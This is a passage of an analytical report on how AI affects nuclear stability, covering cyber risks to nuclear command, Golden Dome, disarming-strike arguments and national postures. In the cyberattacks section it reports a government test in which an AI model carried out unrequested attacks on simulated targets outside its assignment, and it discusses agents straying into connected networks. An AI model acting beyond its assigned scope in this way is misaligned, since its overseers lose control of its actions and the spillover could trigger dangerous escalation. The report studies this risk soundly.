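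The clearest example of entanglement became public only in July, when Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to dramatise the moment, and India is not known to have put nuclear warheads on BrahMos. But his figure is plausible for a fast, low-flying missile, which radar detects late. Image-recognition software could not have determined whether the warhead was nuclear, because radar does not show what is inside a warhead. At most, software could have reported sooner that a missile was coming.

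### Why neither conflict became nuclear

In both conflicts, the attacks left the other side able to retaliate. Russia lost some old bombers and part of one radar station, but kept its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. No Indian strike is known to have destroyed a Pakistani warhead. A nuclear reply would have been disastrous for Russia or Pakistan, and both still had plenty of other options. India and Pakistan also had a mediator. They stopped fighting after four days, and both claimed victory.

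Two conflicts that ended without nuclear use are weak evidence that the risk is small. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, both would still end without it 81 per cent of the time. If the chance were 50 per cent, both would end without it 25 per cent of the time. The conflicts do show that a conventional strike on a nuclear-related site doesn't always lead to nuclear war, but hardly anyone thought it did.

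Neither conflict tested the situation that worries Acton most. Ukraine could not follow its drones with a nuclear strike, so Russia had to fear one only if it believed the United States was behind the drone attack. India could have launched one, but it struck a few bases and soon stopped. A longer war would put more pressure on commanders, especially if the attacker kept finding and hitting radars, command posts and launchers for weeks. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, told Reuters after the ceasefire that nothing had happened this time, but that nobody could rule out a miscalculation in a crisis.

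Success could also make the next attacker bolder. Planners in Delhi and Kyiv have learned that they can hit bases with nuclear-capable aircraft and receive a conventional reply. They may be right about the next occasion too, but the only way for them to find the other side's limit is to cross it. (The campaign against Iran in 2026 says nothing about this limit, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to use.)

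### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A cyberattack could in principle disable or corrupt parts of a state's nuclear command system without destroying anything visible. AI is making computer intrusion easier. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported on the institute's pre-release tests of an OpenAI model. With the company's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model.

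That result matters more for escalation than a high score on an assigned task would. A state might send an AI agent into a rival's logistics network with strict instructions to stay there. If the agent moved on to a connected network that also carried nuclear warning data, the rival would see an attack on its nuclear command, and the state behind it might not know this had happened. Shanahan already considers AI agents an enormous risk to nuclear operations because they can act without anyone directing each step.

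These tests do not show that AI could break into a nuclear command system. Engineers build test networks with at least one weakness for the model to find, and a model that fails can try again. A nuclear network may have no connection to the internet, so an attacker would first need a physical way in, which better software does not provide. Parts of the network may also be old and unusual. For example, one US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Guards and technicians watch these networks closely, and an attacker has no copy to practise on.

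Isolation has limits, though. Shanahan writes that a very large number of non-nuclear networks, sensors and platforms feed into American nuclear command or could connect to it. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, an analysis of an American military instruction, describes early-warning data that also goes directly to regional commanders for use in conventional defence. An attacker who could not reach the launch system might still reach one of these other systems and corrupt what leaders see. Sethi recommends completely separating the system that carries launch orders from the systems for warning and decision support, which implies that not every state has done so.

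AI could also become a target. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that an enemy could tamper with a military model so that it misjudges threats, or extract sensitive data from it. For example, a model that a state trained to check its launchers' camouflage would hold information about what the launchers look like and where they are hidden. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses and odd behaviour in their networks. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more may vary by network, and no public test covers a nuclear one.

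### When spying looks like sabotage

Acton, Li and Zhao point out that a cyberattack, unlike an airstrike, can be hard to distinguish from spying. Both spying and sabotage require hidden access to the system, so a defender who finds code in a command network cannot tell which the intruder intended. Even if technicians establish that the code has only copied files, they cannot be sure its owner won't send it different instructions later. Acton, Li and Zhao say China seems particularly concerned about cyber operations against shared command systems.

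In peacetime, a government that finds foreign code in its military networks can study it for weeks, and may decide to leave it in place and watch it. In a war it may have only hours. Suppose an American strike destroys a Chinese radar, and the next day Chinese engineers find foreign code in a satellite ground station that carries both ordinary military traffic and missile warnings. An American agency may have put the code there years earlier to learn about China's navy. But Chinese commanders would already be wondering whether they were about to lose their warning system, and a recommendation to disperse the nuclear launchers would look prudent to them.

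AI could help the engineers work out faster what the code does. It could also make such discoveries more common by making intrusions easier, and so more frequent, and by improving the defensive software that finds them. Several experts want limits on cyber operations against nuclear command networks. Sethi proposes a ban on cyberattacks against such networks, and Acton suggested a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, though he thought it would be very hard to define and put into practice. A ban on attacks alone would still allow spying, so the engineers would not know whether the code they had found was meant for spying or for attack. Banning spying too would require governments to give up one way of checking that a rival is not preparing to launch.

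## Could a large lead in AI make one state safe from retaliation?

A large lead in AI would probably not make a state safe from Russian or Chinese retaliation, because its attack would have to succeed at several difficult tasks at about the same time, without a rehearsal. Small arsenals are more vulnerable. A rival that fears losing its ability to retaliate may become quicker to launch, or may attack the leader's AI projects, even if that fear is mistaken.

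### The claim

Pimpale, whose plan for exposing submarines appeared above, gives the most detailed version of the claim. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could do most of the design work and paperwork in weapons manufacturing and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. The leading state could then build satellites, missiles and interceptors faster than a rival still paying the old prices could add launchers.

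On Pimpale's account, the attacker has to do six things in one operation:

| Task | Why it is hard | What Pimpale thinks AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Silo missiles can leave within minutes of an alert | Submarine missiles on low trajectories can cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes, and AI-found software flaws could confuse warning systems |
| Destroy every missile submarine | They stay hidden at sea | Cheap satellites and underwater drones would find and follow them |
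| Destroy every mobile launcher | They move and hide | The same satellites would track them |
| Destroy every silo | It takes almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles, and more of them |
| Shoot down the missiles that survive | An interceptor costs more than a missile | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Small, accurate warheads might kill tens of thousands |

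If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the first four tasks, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at all four. Missile defence is central to the argument because it can make up for failures elsewhere. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers had a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and interceptors stop 80 per cent of those, the chance that no warhead gets through is 82 per cent. Against 100 launchers, missile defence raises that chance from 0.6 to 37 per cent, so the attacker would still probably lose a city.

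Small warheads would also be a poor choice against mobile launchers, because each one destroys a smaller area. Larger warheads would kill many more people.

### The price of a missile and the price of stopping it

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival and loses the race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would need to spend only ten cents for each dollar its rival spends.

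That example depends on the price falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would gain by racing.

His evidence makes even a tenfold fall in costs look hard to reach. He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their total on research and development, about 21 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of today's. Getting down to a tenth would mean cutting the remaining costs, which include welders, assembly crews and bought-in parts, by 70 to 80 per cent.

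Pimpale answers that the parts are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, and that cost is spread over very few units. He also expects larger savings on military products, which need more documentation and staff with security clearances. But he concedes that AI is much less advanced in mechanical and electrical engineering than in software.

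The cost ratio also depends on how many interceptors the defender needs for each missile. If a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys that the defender cannot tell from the warhead, the defender needs ten interceptors, one for each object. Even at $100,000 each, ten interceptors cost $1 million, as much as the missile.

Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Suppose an interceptor can reach targets within 800 km before a missile's engine burns out. It covers about 2 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so the defender needs roughly 250 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of a given launch site. Well-chosen orbits would reduce that number. If the rival adds one missile at that site and fires it together with the others, the defender has to add 250 interceptors, which cost $25 million even at the lower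 price.

With 20,000 interceptors in orbit, about 80 would be within reach of any one site, perhaps enough to stop a few dozen missiles that survived a successful first strike. But these figures give very little support to the idea that an AI leader could keep outspending a rival that continued to build missiles.

### Golden Dome

The United States has already started a programme that resembles Pimpale's fifth task. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, later known as Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, described a more modest first stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to stop a surprise "decapitation" strike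 on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not yet ready. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, with extra protection for Washington and US Strategic Command.

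The published costs differ mainly because they describe different systems:

- Trump first gave a price of $175 billion, according to Hussein (2026), in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*.
- Guetlein's current figure is $185 billion through 2035.
- The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices programmes for Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for everything in Trump's order. It worked from the order because the administration had not given details of its design.
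- Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026), from a group that opposes the programme, cites estimates of up to $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive version.

Even the $1.2 trillion Golden Dome shield would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April 2026. A further $18 billion that Trump requested is in doubt. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the system's cost and whether it is needed.

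The orbital interceptors are the least certain part of Golden Dome. Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion to develop prototypes, with flight tests due in 2027. Around the start of December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped some of them from parts of the contest after weak first-stage results. Citing that report, UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* says SpaceX is no longer competing to write the software that manages the armed satellites but is still competing on hardware. The CBO estimates that the interceptor network alone would cost more than $700 billion. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with it unless the cost is acceptable, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

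### What AI does in missile defence

AI would mainly be used in Golden Dome for battle management, or matching interceptors to targets. The first large tests, in summer 2026, mostly checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants an automated network that can detect a threat and respond in milliseconds.

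The Defense Innovation Unit's call for software gives a better idea of what the Pentagon lacks. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes the unit's complaint that existing tools struggle "to distinguish closely spaced objects". The unit wants software that produces results within five seconds of the data arriving, gives each alert a confidence score, and works with analysts or automated systems.

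An invented example shows why a missile defense needs to tell warheads from decoys. Twenty warheads arrive among 180 decoys, and the defender has 100 interceptors that never miss. If the defender cannot tell the objects apart, it hits half of them at random, and on average 10 warheads get through. If software rules out nine in ten decoys, only 38 objects are left, and the defender can stop them all. But if the software also rules out one warhead in ten by mistake, two get through.

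To make so few mistakes, the software has to learn what real warheads and decoys look like, and rivals have a strong incentive to prevent that. They can hide their decoys or change how their missiles behave in tests they know American sensors are monitoring.

The engine of a modern solid-fuel missile burns for less than three minutes, so interceptors meant to hit it in that time would need orders almost at once, leaving a person hardly any time to check the target. Launching a conventional interceptor on a false alarm would be far less dangerous than launching a nuclear weapon, but its target might be a rocket carrying a satellite over Russia or China.

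War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that even the modest first stage is infeasible. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, and no system has been shown to be able to stop a single missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. The commentary predicts that for the next 15 years the Alaskan interceptors will reliably handle only a few missiles carrying simple decoys. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles, and a single Russian submarine could fire 16 with about 100 warheads. The commentary is not neutral, since it calls for cancelling the interceptors in orbit, but the CBO also doubts that the full system could stop an all-out attack.

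Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in May 2025. A shield built to stop 20 North Korean missiles may seem harmless to US officials because Russia and China could overwhelm it, but a Chinese planner would ask how it would perform after an American first strike. In the CSIS estimate described earlier, China would have fewer than 30 working warheads left after such a strike, close to the size of attack the first stage is meant to stop.

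Russia and China can respond to a missile shield without building their own. Russia's Poseidon drone, for example, would avoid missile defences by travelling underwater. How far the two countries will go this time is an open question, which the Congressional Research Service raised for American lawmakers in November 2026.

### What the weaker side can do

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave the fullest reply to claims like Pimpale's in a *Foreign Affairs* article and, in March 2026, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI will improve tracking and missile defence, but argue that an attacker has to be almost certain of destroying all of the defender's nuclear weapons. The defender therefore only has to keep the attacker in doubt, often with simple technology. Netting over a road, for example, can hide a launcher from a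 much more advanced opponent.

The attacker also cannot test the whole operation beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 per cent certainty. Even if the software had a perfect record in exercises, nobody could know whether China had hidden a launcher that the software had missed every time.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that he thinks countermeasures could defeat these approaches even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Glaser's set of papers, discussed above, presents an equally sceptical view of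 disarming a major power.

The weaker side has several ways to stay dangerous:

- It can add targets, even empty ones. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 Chinese silos described earlier would take 640, more than a third of all the warheads the United States has deployed.
- It can add decoys, on the road, at sea or on its missiles, which usually cost less than the weapons they imitate.
- It can launch on warning, so that the attacker's warheads land on empty silos.
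- It can deliver warheads another way, for example with underwater drones near ports or with devices it has smuggled in beforehand.
- It can arrange for retaliation without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, for the commander to open if Britain seems to have been destroyed.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add more extreme options. A state might build a system that launches its nuclear weapons automatically unless its leaders send a coded signal at regular intervals. It might also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which could darken skies worldwide. Missile defences could not stop this, but the threat is hard to believe because the state would be among the victims.

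Pimpale thinks that adding silos and launchers would work only for a while, since the AI leader could add missiles more cheaply. His cost argument is weaker for decoys and empty silos, which the leader would still have to treat as real targets, and it doesn't apply to launch on warning, which needs sensors and a decision but no new weapons. But the cheapest responses tend to be the riskiest. Winter-Levy notes that driving launchers faster causes more accidents, and that giving junior officers the authority to launch protects a force against decapitation but makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

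### How much depends on speed

The replies depend on the weaker side having time to respond. Missile defences take years to build, and rivals can see the satellites being launched. Better software for analysing intelligence is harder to detect. Winter-Levy points out that the United States might suddenly learn far more from images and signals it already collects, and other states might not know that anything had changed.

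*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, imagines the United States acquiring a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet force became harder to destroy, and the Soviets to strike before the Americans did. The essay predicts that automated military research will open similar gaps, equivalent to years or decades of development.

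Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance in AI could create periods when one state is safe from retaliation. They think political and organisational delays would last longer than technical ones, because an armed force would still have to test a system, retrain people and persuade a leader to trust it. They also note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

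A strike on an enemy's nuclear arsenal could tempt a leader even if some weapons would survive it. Many academics hold that a leader would never accept the loss of even a few cities, so destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would bring no useful advantage. The US government has long taken the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and has planned to limit the damage accordingly. Measuring the performance of sensors or interceptors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what leaders would accept.

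Even if deterrence holds, a lead in AI would change where the leading state could fight. Goldstein and Salib expect that state to win more proxy wars, in which the stakes are too low for the other side's nuclear threats to be credible. They argue that a United States that lost the AI race could still protect its own territory but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

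### The danger of acting early

A state that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to act while it still can. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would start a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extraordinarily risky for either to bomb the other's data centres. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already the most likely place for a war between the two countries.

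Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain sole control of decisive AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. Sabotage could range from covert interference with the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), an essay defending the proposal, argues that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that agreed stabilising measures could make those threats safer.

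The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is hard to count or measure, so rivals may disagree about whether a project is close to a decisive lead. Sabotage may only delay a project, since engineers can repair a data centre and copy a model to another one. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only early, because the most capable models already exist once the lead is large. But early on, the evidence is weakest and an attack would look least justified.

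A calculation with invented values shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose a state thinks that losing its deterrent would be half as bad as a nuclear war, and that attacking the leading state's data centres carries a 10 per cent risk of starting one. If the attack were certain to stop the AI project, it would be worth the risk only if the state thought the project had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would be 40 per cent. The leading state doesn't know the other state's estimate, so it can't tell how close it is to being attacked.

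*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, recommends nearly the opposite approach. It draws on the Cold War policies that enabled nuclear forces to ride out an attack, and proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient in the same way. States are less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little, and a state that can recover from an attack has less reason to hurry.

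But MAIM works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. If the United States hardened its data centres so well that China could not sabotage them, China would lose its least violent way of stopping a project it feared. It would then have to accept the American lead or fall back on nuclear threats.

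## How does each of the nine states see its own position?

Leaders who doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack have the most reason to take risks, including risks with AI. Among the nine states, North Korea and Pakistan seem to have the greatest doubts. Chinese strategists have long worried about an American first strike, and China is building up its forces, apparently in response. The United States, Britain and France appear fairly sure that they could retaliate. Russia is harder to explain, because it has the world's largest stockpile but has also gone furthest towards automating retaliation.

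Governments seldom admit to feeling vulnerable, so much of what outsiders believe about their fears is inferred from the weapons they build.

### Horowitz's hypothesis

Horowitz suggests that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in ways that could speed up escalation. Automation can make a nuclear force faster or let a weapon stay at sea for years, but it can also fail unexpectedly. A state that is already sure it can retaliate gains little from automation and still takes on the full risk of such failures.

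For illustration, suppose a system that retaliates without orders halves the chance that a state fails to strike back after a surprise attack, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. It would raise one state's chance of retaliating from 98 to 99 per cent, and another's from 30 to 65 per cent. The second state would gain 35 percentage points, compared with one for the first, at the same risk of an accident.

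According to Horowitz, states that feel weaker in conventional forces may expect to need their nuclear weapons earlier in a war, and so may accept more risk with them. Horowitz also suggests that the type of government may matter. A dictator who distrusts his officers might want a machine that cannot refuse an order, and fewer people between himself and the launch. Democracies such as the United States, Britain and Israel, by contrast, often describe trained people as the key to their military success.

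Horowitz offers all this as a prediction. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, and expects to learn more in the years ahead.

### The United States

American officials worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to load some or all of the reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's arms control official, said the country might need to deploy more weapons if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. According to Kristensen and Korda, neither President Biden nor President Trump had ordered such an increase by the end of 2025. These officials feared that a force built with one large rival in mind might be too small to deter two, but they did not claim that the United States could no longer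 retaliate.

The United States is also struggling to replace its ageing weapons. The new silo missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than first projected, so the Air Force will have to keep the current Minuteman III until at least 2050 instead of the mid-2030s. The first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines is 17 months late, and the Navy may have to extend the lives of up to five older boats. The United States is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, although it promised in 1992 not to, and plans to base its bombers at five airfields instead of three.

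The official American view is mostly that the country must stay ahead in AI. The Trump administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* recognises that AI may create new national-security risks, including in nuclear and radiological weapons, but Saalman notes that it puts competitiveness before regulation. The AI danger officials discuss most in their own systems is unreliability. Horowitz says the difficulty of fully testing systems that use AI is a key obstacle to the American armed forces adopting them.

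He thinks confidence in retaliation may be one reason senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system. General Cotton sounded warmer when he testified about bringing AI into the "nuclear systems architecture", although he also promised that people would stay in control. The most recent nuclear posture review dates from 2022, so the Trump administration has not formally set out its own position.

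### Russia

The Russian government's main declared worry is that the United States could weaken its nuclear force with conventional weapons and then intercept whatever Russia had left to launch. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists missile defences, accurate non-nuclear missiles, hypersonic weapons and strike drones among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and presented them as an answer to American missile defence, which the United States had been free to expand since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

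Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, but Sarmat, its new heavy missile, is more than eight years behind schedule. Most of Sarmat's test launches have failed, and a failure in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Kristensen and Korda attribute these problems to Western sanctions, poor industrial performance and competition from conventional weapons needed for the war in Ukraine. They also think the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in that war could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. This is an outside inference, but it is consistent with Russia's 2024 doctrine, which widened the conditions for nuclear use.

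Russia continues to invest in weapons that could get around a missile shield. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and claimed it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Earlier tests had ended in catastrophic failures, and Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably still several years from deployment. Russia also claimed to have tested Poseidon that month. On 1 November it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon. The submarine may enter service in late 2026.

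Drones have already affected how Russia bases its bombers. Satellite images from 2025 show that it moved significant numbers of them from their two main bases to Belaya, Dyagilevo and Olenya. Ukraine attacked all three in June with smuggled drones. Spreading bombers out makes it harder to destroy them with a few missiles, but it is less useful against an enemy who can launch drones from a lorry near any airfield.

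### China

In its white papers of May and November 2025, the Chinese government said it would keep its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and would never use nuclear weapons first. It says the forces are meant to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. In Saalman's summary of the papers, the government does not explain why the minimum has risen so much.

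The usual explanation, which many Chinese specialists share, starts with China's fear of American conventional weapons combined with missile defence. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy much of China's nuclear force without the United States using a nuclear weapon. A Chinese leader would then have to decide whether the no-first-use promise still applied. If he did retaliate, American interceptors might stop the few remaining missiles. China objected strongly to an American missile-defence battery in South Korea in 2016 and 2017 for similar reasons. The battery could not defend the United States, but Beijing complained that its radar could look into China.

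A hypothetical example shows why adding launchers is a natural response. In it, the United States has 40 interceptors and fires four at each incoming missile, so it can stop ten. A first strike destroys 90 per cent of China's missiles.

- If China starts with 100 missiles, ten survive and the interceptors stop them all.
- If it starts with 300, thirty survive and 20 get through.

In this example, China can now retaliate even though its missiles are no harder to find and its warheads are no better at evading interceptors. This assumes that the attacker still destroys nine in ten missiles when there are three times as many, which would be difficult.

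Kristensen and Korda also think China's recent moves to deploy a few warheads with operational forces and build an early-warning system would strengthen its ability to retaliate. China has refitted its submarines with a longer-range missile, the JL-3, which lets them stay closer to home.

Survival may not be China's only motive for enlarging its arsenal. American officials and analysts often suspect that it wants to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, or that its leaders think a great power should have a larger arsenal. Kristensen and Korda list several causes common to all nuclear-armed states, including ageing weapons, lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties. The Chinese government has not published an explanation that would settle the matter.

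China's weapons provide some clues to how it sees its position. China has had the technology to put several warheads on one missile since the early 1980s but did not do so until 2014. As far as outsiders know, the missiles in its three new silo fields carry only one warhead each. A government planning to strike first would probably want as many warheads as possible on each missile. Spreading single warheads across many silos makes more sense for a state that expects to be attacked.

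A weapon that China tested in 2021 is harder to interpret. It can put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down on a target from an unexpected direction. That would help a retaliatory strike avoid missile defences or a first strike avoid early warning.

Saalman found that Chinese experts worry AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, intensify arms races and escalation, and lead to the misuse of nuclear weapons. Chinese journals also closely cover American work on drone swarms and generative AI, and Chinese institutes are pursuing similar capabilities.

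Some Chinese scholars are less worried. In a 2018 Tsinghua University report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could calm relations between states that do not trust each other, since each would have more credible information about the other. They wrote that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level, and gave the example of strengthening missile silos to withstand a first strike. They also thought AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. Their argument works better for a state with silos strong enough to survive a first strike than for one that relies on hiding its weapons, which a rival's better reconnaissance could expose.

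China's position seems to be improving overall. Its force is larger, more varied and harder to destroy than it was ten years ago, although its leaders may not yet feel safe.

### Britain and France

Britain and France see Russia as the main threat, and both have new doubts about the United States. The doubts are more serious for Britain, which draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Kristensen and Korda report significant concern in 2025 about whether that partnership was reliable under President Trump.

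Britain's nuclear force is also under strain. Its submarines patrolled for 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and now reportedly stay at sea for 150 to 200, which may have contributed to accidents and errors. The first replacement submarine was due in 2028 but will not enter service until the early 2030s. Britain has not successfully tested a Trident missile in more than a decade. The last attempt, in 2024, failed because of test equipment strapped to the missile, so the failure is weak evidence about whether an operational missile would work.

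In 2021 the British government raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, citing new technological and doctrinal threats without naming the technologies. Better submarine detection is the AI-enabled threat that would matter most to Britain, though this is an inference from the structure of its nuclear force, not a published British assessment. With the F-35As it plans to buy, Britain will also rejoin NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. The aircraft would give it a second way to deliver nuclear weapons, but the bombs would be American and Britain could not use them without the US president's approval.

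France does not rely on another country's missiles, and its leaders seem more confident. In March 2025, after Germany's incoming chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he wanted to discuss nuclear sharing, President Macron opened a debate on whether French nuclear weapons could protect European allies. A government worried about the survival of its own deterrent would be unlikely to offer it to others. Macron also plans to add two squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale fighters at Luxeuil in eastern France by 2035, which would probably double the number of such aircraft.

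French engineers are preparing for the threat of missile defence. Kristensen and Korda think each new version of France's submarine missile, the M51, has a longer range and is better at getting through defences. The third version entered service in October 2025, and the government has ordered a fourth. France is also developing a manoeuvrable hypersonic cruise missile for the mid-2030s.

### India and Pakistan

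India remains heavily focused on Pakistan, but over the past decade it has invested more in longer-range weapons that seem intended for China, which has more than three times as many warheads as India. In March 2024 India tested the Agni-V missile with several warheads. It also has a third missile submarine, reportedly commissioned in April 2026, and expects a fourth in 2027. The two newer boats each have eight missile tubes, twice as many as each of the first two.

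Against China, however, India's sea-based force is still weak. Its first submarine, the *Arihant*, carries the K-15 missile, whose range of several hundred kilometres is too short to reach most of China from the Bay of Bengal. The longer-range K-4 probably needs more tests before it is fully operational. India's missile programme can therefore make Pakistan feel less safe while barely improving India's position against China.

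Indian officials say little about how AI might threaten their nuclear forces. Government publications on military AI mostly deal with drones and other uncrewed systems for stopping border incursions, militants and smugglers, and for conventional tasks such as hunting submarines. Retired officers and academics are more open. According to Saalman, the officers call for human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures, and the academics write about how AI in nuclear systems or nuclear power plants could cause escalation.

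Pakistan mainly fears India. Because India's conventional forces are much larger, Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has developed short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. Pakistan also worries about India's growing missile defences. In 2017 the Pakistani military said it was developing the Ababeel, a medium-range missile designed to carry several warheads, so that its missiles could survive in a region where such defences were spreading. The next successful test came more than six years later, and according to unconfirmed reports, another launch failed in August 2025.

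The fighting in May 2025 probably made Pakistan feel less secure, since India struck bases that analysts link to Pakistan's nuclear forces. That September the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast missiles able to carry nuclear warheads against another. He presented this as a warning about AI, although the Harop drones that India used rely on an older kind of autonomy. In August 2025 the government announced a new army rocket force, which outsiders generally expect to handle conventional missiles. This would give Pakistan more ways to answer an Indian strike before it had to consider nuclear weapons.

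Horowitz suggests that Pakistan, like North Korea, might find automation relatively tempting. But its nuclear practices have been cautious so far, since it apparently still stores its warheads separately.

### Israel

Israel's leaders have said for decades that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. Israel has not declared its arsenal and has no official nuclear doctrine, so any account of how it sees its nuclear position is an inference.

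Israel's main adversary, Iran, has no nuclear weapons, which makes Israel's situation unlike those of the other eight. None of Israel's enemies in the region could carry out a nuclear first strike. Israel has tried to keep it that way by bombing a reactor in Iraq in 1981, another in Syria in 2007 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran's missiles still threaten Israeli cities and air bases, but the wars of 2025 and 2026 left Iran much weaker, so Israel's position in the region has probably improved.

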